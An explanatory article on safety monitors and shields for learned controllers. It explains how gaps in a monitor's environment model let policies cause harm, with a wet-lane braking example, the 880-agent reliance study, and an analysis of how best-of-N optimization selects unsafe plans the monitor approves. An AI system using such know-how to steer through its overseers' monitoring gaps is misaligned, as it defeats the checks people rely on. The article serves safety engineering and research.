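# How optimizing policies exploit gaps in a safety monitor's model of the environment

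## Safety monitors and the models they rely on

A safety monitor is a component that checks a decision-maker's proposed actions before they take effect and intervenes when it predicts danger. Engineers attach monitors to aircraft, cars and drones, and increasingly to machine-learned controllers that nobody can verify line by line. Monitors are appealing mainly because they can be much simpler than the systems they check, since they have to recognise danger but don't have to work out how to do the job well.

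To predict danger, a monitor needs a model of its environment, and this model (the abstraction) is always a simplification. If it leaves out something that matters, it will predict safety in some situations where the real environment produces harm. Such a set of situations is a gap, and an unsafe action that the monitor lets through is a false acceptance. Gaps are a more serious problem when the controller is learned, because it may not enter them only by chance. Training pushes it towards whatever earns the most reward, and if the rewarding behaviour lies inside a gap, training can lead the controller there while the monitor approves every step.

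The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter is a monitor with a good record. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a flight in May 2016 on which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system predicted a collision, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system overrode a human pilot, but the same arrangement can be used with a neural network, because the monitor's calculation doesn't depend on how the commands are produced.

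### Policies, rewards and Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, and training changes the policy to earn more reward.

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines it by a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. Training aims to maximize the expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means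 that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to contain everything that affects what happens next, which is hard to achieve outside a simulator.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a delivery drone on a grid of cells. From one cell, the action "north" takes the drone north with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it diagonally into a building. In one simulation, the wind displaced the drone five per cent of the time. An agent trained without a monitor settled on the shortest and narrowest route, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building, even though collisions reduced its reward. This can happen because the agent is trained to maximize total reward, and the gain from a shorter route can outweigh the collision penalty.

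### How engineers build a shield

A shield is a monitor that a program computes from a formal model and a safety rule. It permits only actions that leave the agent able to keep following the rule in that model. Alshiekh and colleagues explain the construction with the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. A learned controller opens and closes the inflow valve, trying to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

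The engineer first turns the rule into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads what happens each second and moves to an error state as soon as something breaks the rule. For the tank, the automaton has to track how recently the valve changed.

The abstraction is a second automaton that reads the same events, but its error state means that the environment has done something the engineer had ruled out. In the tank's abstraction, water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and not at all when it is closed, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. The abstraction omits the heater's energy use because the rule does not depend on it. Alshiekh and colleagues count an automaton as an abstraction only if no sequence of events that the real process can produce drives it into its error state. It may still allow much that the real tank would never do.

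A program then runs the two automata side by side and treats the pair as a game between the environment, which picks the next observation, and the system, which picks the next action. The system loses if the rule's automaton reaches its error state while the abstraction's has not. For the tank, the game has 602 states.

Könighofer and colleagues describe solving the game by working backwards from the losing states. Starting with the set of losing states, the algorithm repeatedly adds every state from which, whatever the agent does, some response by the environment leads into the set. It stops when no more states qualify, and its running time grows linearly with the size of the graph. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield permits exactly those actions that stay inside it whatever the next observation is.

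For the tank, the resulting shield blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres. The level is still safe at 94 litres, but an open valve stays open for three seconds. In that time the inflow may reach 2 litres per second with no outflow, so opening the valve could add 6 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this with a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before its instruments show anything abnormal.

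A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield (or pre-shield) gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose, then replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The designer of a post-posed shield must decide what reward the agent gets when the shield overrides its choice. One option lets the agent keep proposing unsafe actions without penalty, so the final policy may come to depend on the shield.

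Some environments don't allow absolute safety, and many shields work with probabilities instead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits the action if the risk stays under a threshold, such as 0.05 over the next fifteen steps.

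A shield that assumes the agent will act "as safely as possible afterwards" can allow too much risk even when its model is accurate. Könighofer and colleagues give a small example in which one action leads to disaster with probability 0.1, another is harmless, and the rule allows a total risk of 0.1 over four steps. The shield permits the risky action at every step, because the agent could always behave safely from then on. An agent that takes it all four times runs a risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. Stricter designs count past risks, but they tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

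### What the proof covers

The guarantee for an absolute shield is conditional. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, under their shield, the rule's automaton can reach its error state only after the abstraction's automaton has reached its own. As long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows, no policy can break the rule, no matter how the agent learned it or how badly it performs during training. In a second simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, the shield's model allowed for every move that another, hostile drone could make. The shielded agent never collided during training and learned its task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed.

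If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, that counts as a win for the system in the game. Alshiekh and colleagues need this convention because otherwise the shield would have to guard against environments that the engineer had declared impossible, and might have no action left to permit. But they also merge all such outcomes into a single "paradise state", from which every action leads to another winning state. A shield built this way therefore stops blocking actions once the environment has contradicted its model. Practical systems can add a fallback for unexpected states, such as braking or landing, but the proof does not cover the fallback's effects.

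Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield's guarantees are always relative to the model, and that if the model misses an aspect that matters for safety, the shield cannot prevent the resulting harm.

Engineers usually leave features out of a model deliberately, because a model with every feature of the environment would be too large to solve. In the workflow that Pranger and Könighofer describe, the engineer keeps only the features relevant to the safety rule, and a translation function maps each observation to a state of the smaller model, discarding the other features. Könighofer and colleagues mention temperature as a feature that a drone's shield might safely ignore. That is probably right on most days, but less certain when ice can form on the rotors. The engineer decides which features are relevant before the proof begins, and the proof does not cover that decision. Pranger and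 Könighofer have automated much of the remaining work, but they say that the user still has the burden of writing the model.

Researchers have tried to make safety monitors less dependent on an accurate model of the environment. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* that traditional shields need a complete model of the environment for long-term guarantees, while a variant called probabilistic logic shielding doesn't need one but looks only one or a few steps ahead. Their method replaces the hand-written model with a learned estimate of long-term safety, which can also be wrong. Robust shields, like those in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), keep the explicit model but allow for a range of error in it.

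### Runtime assurance and the Simplex design

Control engineers developed their own approach to monitors, called runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control from an unverified controller to a trusted backup or corrects the unverified controller's commands. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which has a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which one is in control. On the F-16, the safe controller performs a single manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft to wings level and then pulling up at five times the force of gravity. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the inventors of Simplex wanted a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems, and engineers later adapted it to deep learning and reinforcement learning.

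A monitor of this sort must act before a rule is broken. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that currently break no rule from what they call the safe set, the states from which the system can still avoid breaking one. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it cannot stop in time. If the car can slow down at a rate a, it can stop within a distance D only when v² ≤ 2aD, where v is its speed. This inequality defines the safe set, and the monitor must switch to braking before the car leaves it.

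Monitors differ in how they locate the boundary. An explicit monitor has a safe set that engineers worked out in advance. At run time, it uses the model to predict the system's state one step after the proposed command and checks whether that state is in the set. An implicit monitor makes the same one-step prediction, then simulates the backup controller step by step from the predicted state. It accepts the command if the simulated path avoids harm and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a car at rest or an aircraft circling at a safe height. The F-16 system is an implicit monitor that simulates the recovery manoeuvre and compares the predicted path with stored terrain data.

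The choice is mostly about when to do the computation. For complicated systems, engineers often cannot compute a large safe set in advance, and the sets they can compute tend to be smaller than necessary. Simulation avoids that problem and adapts more easily when the model changes, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that it becomes more sensitive to noise as the simulated path gets longer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a similar divide among current Simplex systems, some of which rely on precomputed switching conditions while others construct their proofs as the system runs.

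Explicit and implicit monitors have similar gaps because both start from the same model of how the system responds to a command. The explicit monitor's precomputed boundary includes the model's errors, and the implicit monitor repeats them at every simulated step. Hobbs and colleagues state that when the real system deviates significantly from the model, safety guarantees derived from the model no longer hold. They also discuss models with a bounded disturbance term, for which the monitor must ensure safety under every disturbance within the bound. This protects the system only against real disturbances that stay within that bound.

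*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents Simplex as a way to let a learned controller act only while the assumptions behind its safety hold. That is the right aim, but a monitor can check an assumption at run time only if it has a relevant measurement.

Designers are also under steady pressure to make monitors intervene late. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues provably interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then lead to a violation of the rule. The F-16 programme ranked the requirement not to interfere with the pilot above the requirement to prevent collisions. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers based their criterion for a nuisance on test flights in which pilots dived towards the ground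 and pulled out when they felt they had to. A recovery did not count as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. These choices are sensible, but they use up the margin that might otherwise have absorbed an error in the model.

### The wet lane

In a simple example, a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a two-lane road, and both lanes lead to the same pedestrian crossing. A learned policy chooses the lane and speed, and earns more reward the sooner the car arrives. When someone is on the crossing, a braking monitor compares the car's distance from the crossing with its stopping distance. As soon as the two are equal, the monitor takes over and brakes as hard as the tyres allow.

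The stopping distance follows from setting the car's kinetic energy, ½mv², equal to the work that friction does over the distance d, which is μmgd. The mass cancels, and

d = v² / (2μg),

where g is 9.8 m/s² and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road. Mendes, Perna and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time Object and Event Detection Service through Computer Vision and Edge Computing*, use this formula to predict collisions from street cameras, and note that it leaves out reaction time. The monitor in the example has μ fixed at 0.8, which Nave, in *Stopping Distance for Auto*, gives as a nominal value for good tyres on a good road. The monitor's answer at 20 m/s is therefore about 25.5 metres.

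One of the two lanes is wet. Mendes and colleagues reproduce friction values of 0.7 to 0.8 for dry asphalt or concrete, 0.4 to 0.5 for the same surfaces when wet, and 0.1 to 0.2 for ice. The table below uses values from those ranges to give the car's speed at the crossing if full braking begins 25.5 metres away.

| Surface | μ | Distance needed to stop from 20 m/s | Speed at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
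| Dry, as the monitor assumes | 0.8 | 25.5 m | 0 m/s |
| Dry, low end of the range | 0.7 | 29.2 m | 7.1 m/s |
| Wet, high end of the range | 0.5 | 40.8 m | 12.2 m/s |
| Wet, low end of the range | 0.4 | 51.0 m | 14.1 m/s |
| Ice, low end of the range | 0.1 | 204.1 m | 18.7 m/s |

At μ = 0.4 the car needs about 51 metres to stop. The monitor intervenes as its designers intended and the brakes work, but the car still reaches the crossing at 14.1 m/s, with half its kinetic energy left. At the car's initial speed, the gap is the stretch of the wet lane between 51 and 25.5 metres from an occupied crossing, where the monitor's model wrongly predicts that braking can still avert a collision.

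The monitor's state includes distance and speed but not road surface, so it gives the same verdict for a car in the wet lane as for one in the dry lane at the same distance and speed. Simulating the braking manoeuvre instead of using the formula would not help, because the simulation also needs a value for μ. The car's motion reveals the error only once the brakes are on, with 25.5 metres left, when the car loses 3.9 m/s each second under full braking instead of the predicted 7.8.

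The wet lane is also empty, so a policy that takes it arrives sooner and earns more reward. The water makes the lane dangerous, but nothing bad happens on trips when nobody is on the crossing. The policy can collect the extra reward without any information about friction, because that reward comes from the lack of traffic.

Fixing μ at 0.4 would close this gap, but it would double the stopping distance that the monitor assumes on dry roads, and it would still fail on ice. Designers of real vehicles face the same trade-off. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye were using in a fleet of automated test vehicles. The RSS rule for following another car is provably safe, given assumed limits on how hard each car can brake. If both cars are travelling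 at 25 m/s and the lead car can brake at up to 1 g, the rule requires a following distance of 40.5 metres when the follower can brake at 0.6 g or more. The distance rises to 70.3 metres if the follower can brake at only 0.4 g. At 0.05 g, on ice, it is 695.3 metres, which is too long to be practical on a dry road.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories, proving safety within each, and having the vehicle switch between them as conditions change. They acknowledge that this only moves the uncertainty to whether the vehicle has selected the right category, which can depend on very local details. In one of their examples, the lead car brakes on a cleared track through the snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

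## Accident, coverage loss, reliance, exploitation and targeting

Two cars can hit a pedestrian in the wet lane at the same speed for different reasons. One driver may have come across the water by chance, while training may have taught the other to use the lane because it is faster. The monitor makes the same mistake both times, but only the second driver has a reason to keep using the lane. To tell such cases apart, engineers need a baseline called a reference policy, which nobody has optimized against the monitor.

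### Five drivers

Suppose that several drivers each make 100,000 trips past the crossing. A situation counts as dangerous if it would end in a collision without the monitor. The monitor's coverage under a given driver is the share of these situations that it averts. With D dangerous situations and coverage C, the number of collisions is

D × (1 − C).

The figures in the table are invented. They assume that the monitor averts every dangerous situation in the dry lane and none in the wet lane.

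| Driver | Collisions with the monitor off | Collisions with the monitor on | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference driver | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| More skilful driver | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Driver who leaves the braking to the monitor | 2,000 | 100 | 95% |
| Driver trained into the wet lane | 100 | 90 | 10% |

An accident is harm in a gap that the policy enters no more often than the reference policy does. The reference driver ignores which lane is faster, and it sometimes meets the water when someone is on the crossing. Its five collisions are accidents. They prove that the monitor has a gap, but training did nothing to cause them.

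Coverage loss is a fall in coverage from the reference policy to the trained one. The more skilful driver brakes in time almost everywhere, so its dangerous situations in the dry lane drop from 95 to 4. In the wet lane they drop only from 5 to 4, perhaps because the water misleads the driver as well as the monitor. Coverage falls from 95 to 50 per cent, even though there are fewer collisions, because the driver has fixed most of the errors that the monitor used to catch. Someone who tracked coverage alone would mistakenly conclude that something had gone wrong.

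A policy relies on the monitor when it needs the monitor's interventions to behave safely or succeed. The third driver never brakes for pedestrians, because the monitor does it. With the monitor off, this driver would have 2,000 collisions. Reliance is a matter of degree, since even the reference driver has 95 more collisions without the monitor than with it.

Exploitation has two conditions. Optimization must have made the policy enter a gap more often, and it must have done so because entering the gap earns reward. Neither condition requires the policy to know that a monitor exists. The driver that learned to use the wet lane meets the first condition, because it has as many dangerous situations as the reference driver but 90 of them are now in the gap. To check the second, engineers could put the same traffic in both lanes and train the driver again. If it chose the wet lane because it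 was faster, its lane choices should now match the reference driver's.

Targeting means that the policy's behaviour depends on where the gap is and would change if the gap moved. Suppose both lanes are wet and the left lane has less traffic. The monitor uses the correct friction value for the right lane but 0.8 for the left, so the gap is on the left. Engineers then swap the two values, which moves the gap to the right lane without changing the water or the traffic. A driver that only learned to take the emptier lane stays on the left, while a driver that targets the gap moves to the right. Moving could benefit the driver because a monitor that overestimates friction brakes later, and the pedestrian may have left the crossing by then.

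The driver has to make this change without further training, so it must be able to observe something that depends on the gap's location, such as the distance at which the monitor starts to brake. Retraining the driver after the swap would instead test whether training leads it to the gap's new location. "Targeting" here means moving towards the gap, since a driver that kept out of the gap would also change lanes when the gap moved.

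A policy can fall under several of these headings at once, and a single measurement can mislead. Switching the monitor off, the natural test for reliance, makes the exploiting driver look almost independent of it. The driver's collisions rise only from 90 to 100, because the monitor was preventing so few of them.

### Wrong dynamics and missing harms

The monitor in the wet lane has a model error: it mispredicts the car's motion because its friction value is wrong. With a specification error, the prediction may be accurate, but the safety rule omits the harm. If the rule covers only people on the crossing, a monitor with perfect friction data will still approve a car that passes a cyclist at 20 m/s with ten centimetres to spare. Both errors create gaps, but a road-surface sensor could correct only the model error.

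The formal definition of a safety problem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) lists the transition probabilities separately from the failure set, which contains the states that the system must never enter. An engineer can get either one right and the other wrong.

An experiment with a humanoid robot shows how much depends on the failure set. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to keep every part of its body out of marked regions, which stood for the space that people occupy. They define safety as protecting people, so a fall does not count as unsafe. When someone pushed the robot too hard for it to stay both upright and clear of the region, it gave up its balance and fell away from the region. It kept clear in 85 per cent of trials, the highest rate among the methods they tested, but earned less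 task reward than the others. Falling away is sensible next to a person, but the filter would not intervene if the robot were about to fall on something fragile outside the marked region.

Model errors can be hard to notice because a model may predict reward well and still lack a variable that matters for safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in learned models that predict the consequences of actions, where two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that determines whether an action is safe. The road surface is such a variable in the wet-lane example, since it has no effect on arrival time until the car has to brake. The survey also distinguishes these errors from deliberate manipulation of a system's data or sensors, and none of the five drivers requires an attacker.

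### How a policy comes to rely on its monitor

Reliance can begin with how a learning algorithm records experience. Suppose the driver proposes to accelerate towards an occupied crossing, and the monitor brakes instead. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains that an on-policy algorithm, which learns from the current policy's own choices, must store the action the policy proposed together with the result of the action the monitor substituted. The driver's records therefore contain an acceleration followed by a safe stop. In effect, the algorithm trains in an environment where the monitor prevents dangerous proposals from having bad consequences.

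This can make learning much easier. In one experiment by Pranger and Könighofer, an unshielded agent that could slip into lava reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. Shielded agents earned a high reward early and had few violations. In another experiment, they write, the shield lets the agent focus on its task instead of learning to avoid danger by trial and error. But an agent that doesn't need to learn to avoid danger may never do so.

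The usual remedy is to penalize interventions. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract from the reward a multiple of the squared difference between the proposed action and the corrected one. An optimal policy would then never propose an action that needed correcting, although they note that a policy trained in practice may still propose some. They do not regard reliance as a problem if the monitor stays in place after training.

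In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), larger penalties made a simulated running robot safer once it was deployed but lowered its return.

Other researchers want to remove the monitor after training, for instance because a humanoid robot has little computing power to spare. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) warn that a policy trained only behind a filter may never internalize the safety constraint. They trained a policy with both a filter and a safety term in the reward, and it let a real humanoid robot climb stairs and avoid obstacles without the filter.

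A policy that learns about danger only from interventions will learn the monitor's model of danger. In the wet-lane example, the monitor brakes at 25.5 metres, so a driver can avoid every penalty by braking at 26. That is enough on a dry road, but in the wet lane the car would still reach the crossing at about 14 m/s. The penalty ends the driver's reliance on the monitor but doesn't close the gap in the monitor's model.

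### A test with 880 agents

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, carried out an early and unusually large study of reliance. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, monitor and training configuration. The five training configurations were:

- no monitor
- no monitor, but a penalty for breaking the safety rule
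- a monitor and no penalty
- a monitor and a penalty for each intervention
- a monitor whose corrected actions went into the training data as if the agent had chosen them.

They then tested the final policies over 100 attempts at the task, with the monitor on and with it off.

In the main task, a small spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another. To dock, it must come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 m/s. The monitor enforces a speed limit that falls as the craft approaches, from about 0.5 m/s at 150 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres.

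The table shows the share of successful dockings in the two-dimensional version of this task, first with the monitor on and then with it off. All the agents in the table learned with PPO, a common on-policy algorithm. Unlike the Simplex monitors, the minimal-correction monitors change the agent's command only as much as safety requires.

| Monitor | Agents trained without it | Agents trained with it, no penalty | Agents trained with it and a penalty |
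|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Simplex | 0.73 → 0.27 | 0.92 → 0.34 | 0.73 → 0.46 |
| Explicit Simplex | 0.60 → 0.47 | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.88 → 0.89 |
| Implicit minimal-correction | 0.49 → 0.20 | 0.96 → 0.19 | 0.95 → 0.77 |
| Explicit minimal-correction | 0.61 → 0.37 | 0.96 → 0.23 | 0.93 → 0.80 |

In the best-known result, scores for agents trained with the implicit Simplex monitor fell from 0.92 to 0.34 when it was turned off. Hamilton and colleagues take such a drop as a sign that an agent has learned to depend on the monitor. But scores for agents that had never trained with this monitor also fell without it, from 0.73 to 0.27. Most of the drop may therefore have little to do with training with the monitor, because it helps any poorly performing agent dock. The evidence of learned dependence is stronger for the minimal-correction monitors. Agents trained with them lost more than 0.7 when the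 monitors were turned off, while the other agents lost less than 0.3.

Penalizing interventions reduced reliance in several settings. With the two minimal-correction monitors, the penalty cut the loss to less than 0.2 and barely changed success with the monitor on. The loss also shrank with the implicit Simplex monitor, but partly because the success rate with the monitor on fell.

Agents trained with the explicit Simplex monitor but without a penalty still needed the monitor to dock safely. Their success rate at docking hardly changed when it was turned off, but that rate doesn't measure whether the craft kept to the speed limit on the way. With the monitor off, these agents broke the limit on about 155 steps in an average run of 230, while the agents trained with a penalty broke it about once in a run of 700 steps.

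The pendulum agents, which had to keep a pole upright, generally showed no reliance. The PPO agents succeeded every time, with or without a penalty, and the monitor never had to intervene when it was on, so the task gave them almost nothing to rely on. The exception was the group that had learned from corrected actions, whose agents lasted the full 200 steps with the monitor but only 65 on average without it.

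Individual agents differed widely from these averages. Hamilton and colleagues found that the random seed at the start of training could determine whether an agent became dependent, and ten agents per combination is a small sample. The off-policy algorithm in the study, which can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose, rarely learned to dock, so its success rates are weak evidence about reliance.

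The most consistent approach, judged by performance with the monitor off, was to train without a monitor and penalize violations. This works in simulation, where a crash does no damage, but on real hardware the agent would have to commit violations to learn from them.

### When reliance costs nothing

If the monitor stays on after training, the policy's performance without it matters less. Oh and colleagues study this situation and prove that a policy need not lose anything in the long run by training behind a safety filter it has no information about.

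The theorem concerns a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. An action is safe here if it cannot take the system out of its safe set. The proof also assumes that the environment and the reward do not change over time, that the reward is bounded, and that every training episode starts in the safe set. The same filter must run during training and afterwards.

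Under these conditions, the system never fails during training, whatever the policy proposes. Any algorithm that would converge in an ordinary environment of this kind also converges behind the filter. If a policy's return behind the filter is within a small amount ε of the best possible there, it is also within ε of the best return any safe policy could achieve.

The main step of the proof is short. Let Q(s, a) be the immediate reward for action a in state s plus the discounted value of what follows, and let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter lets through when the policy proposes a. Then

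max over all a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe a of Q(s, a).

The two sides are equal because the filter turns every proposal into a safe action and lets every safe action through. A policy that can propose anything can therefore take the same actions as a policy restricted to safe ones, so the best achievable return is the same. This holds even if the policy has no information about the filter and the reward has no safety term.

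This is compatible with what Hamilton and colleagues found, because the theorem compares policies with the filter on. The theorem also doesn't limit reliance on the filter. Wherever the filter would override the policy, the policy loses no more reward for a reckless proposal than for a careful one if both lead to the same executed action.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two tasks. One filter, an implicit monitor with a learned fallback manoeuvre, allowed no violations in five training runs per task. Another, which used a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as unfiltered policies.

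More recent work treats the filter as something a policy can learn to use. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the theorem to two-player games and trained simulated four-legged robots to reach a touchdown line before an opponent. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Robots trained behind a learned filter won 76.5 per cent of their games and avoided violations in 90 per cent.

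Wu and colleagues also added the same filter to robots that had trained without one. This made the robots safer by up to 22.4 percentage points, but their win rates changed by no more than 7.4 points and stayed well below those of robots trained with the filter. They kept proposing unsafe moves, and the filter kept interrupting them. Robots trained with the filter learned to "cooperate" with it and developed feints and abrupt turns earlier in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this earlier development to the filter braking or steadying the robot whenever it came close to danger.

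Zhang and colleagues report a similar benefit in a simulated driving task, where a policy trained through the filter earned about twice the return of one that had not adapted to it. Part of this skill may well be reliance on the filter, since a robot can turn harder if the filter will intervene when needed. Neither study measured this by switching the filter off for the policies that had trained with it.

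### When the filter's model is wrong

The theorem guarantees safety only if the filter is right about which actions are safe. Zhang and colleagues restate the theorem for their system and add that it does not guarantee the behaviour of the deployed controller, whose learned filter is an approximation. Wu and colleagues leave imperfect filters as an open problem.

However, much of the proof holds even if the filter's model is wrong. Suppose a filter allows exactly the actions that are safe in its model and still returns some action in an unexpected state. The policy still faces a fixed environment, so the convergence argument still applies. The equation also holds if "safe" on the right-hand side is replaced by "safe according to the filter". Training then moves towards the highest return available from the actions the filter accepts. If some of those actions lead into a gap in the model and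 yield high returns, the optimal policy will take them.

A specification error affects the theorem even less, because every step of the proof still holds when the failure set omits a harm. The policy converges to the best return among policies that avoid the listed failures, and it may cause the unlisted harm whenever doing so increases its return.

Zhang and colleagues give a small example of a safety filter built on a wrong model. A point moves along a line with an acceleration between −1 and 1. The safe zone extends a distance of 1 from the centre, but the reward is highest at a distance of 2. The best safe controller earned a return of −219. One type of filter ignored the limit on acceleration and assumed that the point could change its speed instantly. At a cautious setting of 0.5, a policy trained behind this filter earned −241 and stayed safe in 99.95 per cent of runs that started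 from a recoverable state. At a setting of 3, the policy earned −187, well above the best safe controller's return, and left the safe zone in every run.

A simplified version of the filter shows why the setting matters. Suppose it caps the point's speed at k times the remaining distance x to the edge of the safe zone. Stopping from a speed v takes a distance of v²/2 at full braking, so at the highest permitted speed the point needs k²x²/2. When k is 3, this is more than x wherever x is greater than 2/9, so the filter approves speeds from which the point can't stop in time. When k is 0.5, the stopping distance is less than x everywhere in the zone. The monitor's model omits the acceleration limit here, just as it omits the water in the wet-lane example, so in both cases the monitor overestimates how quickly the system can slow down.

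The result looks like exploitation because the reward leads the policy through states that the filter misjudges. But Zhang and colleagues included it to compare filter designs and did not run a reference policy behind the same filter. Their figures therefore cannot show how much harm training added beyond what such a permissive filter would have allowed anyway.

### How reliance multiplies the cost of a gap

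The driver that leaves braking to the monitor has the same 95 per cent coverage as the reference driver, but twenty times as many collisions. The monitor fails in one case out of twenty, so collisions increase in proportion to how often the driver depends on it. If the monitor were perfect, this driver would have no collisions, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues would be right to see no problem.

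The relying driver enters the gap more often than the reference driver, because it reaches the wet stretch at full speed on trips when the reference driver would already have braked. This isn't exploitation, because the gap gives the relying driver no extra reward. It saves the same time and effort by not braking in the dry lane, where the monitor works. If both lanes had the same traffic, the relying driver would still have 100 collisions, while retraining should bring the exploiting driver back from 90 to about 5.

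Correcting the friction value would help both drivers, but if nobody knows that it is wrong, the two drivers need different remedies. A penalty for interventions gives the relying driver a reason to brake earlier, and as it learns to handle dangerous situations with a proper margin, the monitor has fewer of them to misjudge. The same penalty gives the exploiting driver no reason to change lanes, because the monitor intervenes at the same distance in both lanes. Removing the wet lane's speed advantage would stop the exploitation but would not teach the relying driver to brake.

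The effects of reliance and exploitation also multiply. A driver that left all its braking to the monitor and also preferred the wet lane could have 2,000 dangerous situations, 90 per cent of them in the gap. That would cause 1,800 collisions, compared with 100 from reliance alone and 90 from exploitation alone.

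## Why optimization selects a monitor's errors

A monitor can have a gap for years with little harm if the policy rarely enters it. In the wet-lane example, the reference driver has 5 collisions in 100,000 trips and the driver trained into the wet lane has 90, behind the same monitor. Training leads a policy into a gap in this way only when four conditions hold together:

- The monitor has a gap.
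- The policy can reach the gap, and sometimes does so during training.
- Behaviour inside the gap earns more reward than the alternatives outside it.
- Whatever the reward deducts for the harm is too small to cancel that gain.

The wet lane meets all four conditions, and the exploitation stops if any one of them fails. If the monitor had the correct friction value for each lane, it would start braking 51 metres from an occupied crossing and the car would stop in time. If a barrier closed the wet lane, or the driver never tried it in training, the driver could not learn to prefer it. If both lanes had the same traffic, driving in the wet lane would bring no extra reward. If collisions reduced the reward enough, the driver would learn to keep out of the wet lane.

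When harm is rare, the penalty needed to deter it can be large. Suppose the driver gains one unit of reward per trip by preferring the wet lane. It has 85 more collisions per 100,000 trips than the reference driver, so a penalty of P per collision lowers its average reward by 0.00085 × P per trip. The penalty outweighs the gain only if P is more than about 1,176. At a penalty of 1,000, one collision cancels the gain from 1,000 trips, but the driver still earns more reward on average by preferring the wet lane.

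Rare harm is also hard to learn from. At 90 collisions per 100,000 trips, a driver that made 500 training trips would have about a 64 per cent chance of having no collisions, in which case its experience would give it no reason to avoid the lane.

Unsafe plans that get past the monitor often earn more reward than safe ones, because engineers mostly write safety rules against behaviour that increases reward, such as driving faster, passing closer or skipping a check. A gap in the monitor's model also cannot lower the highest reward among approved plans, because it only adds plans to the approved set. It raises that maximum if at least one of the unsafe plans it adds earns more than every approved safe plan, and one such plan is enough for a strong optimizer to exploit the gap.

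### Choosing the best of many approved plans

Suppose a planner can produce 1,000 equally likely plans, of which 20 are unsafe. The monitor rejects 19 of the unsafe plans and approves the other one, along with all 980 safe plans, so it judges 999 of the 1,000 correctly. An approved plan picked at random would have a 1 in 981 chance of being unsafe, or about 0.1 per cent, compared with 2 per cent without the monitor.

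Now let the planner draw N approved plans at random, with repeats allowed, and carry out the one that earns the most. If the unsafe plan earns more than any other, the planner carries it out whenever it turns up among the draws. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − 1/981)^N.

The table gives this probability and also the probability when nine of the safe plans earn more than the unsafe one. In that case, the optimizer selects the unsafe plan only if it appears and none of the nine does.

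| Approved plans drawn | Unsafe plan chosen, if it earns most | Unsafe plan chosen, if nine safe plans earn more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 63.9% | 0.006% |

The monitor's accuracy is the same in every row, but the risk rises with the number of draws. With 20 draws, the risk is back to 2 per cent, the same as choosing at random with no monitor. With 1,000 draws, the planner picks the unsafe plan more often than not.

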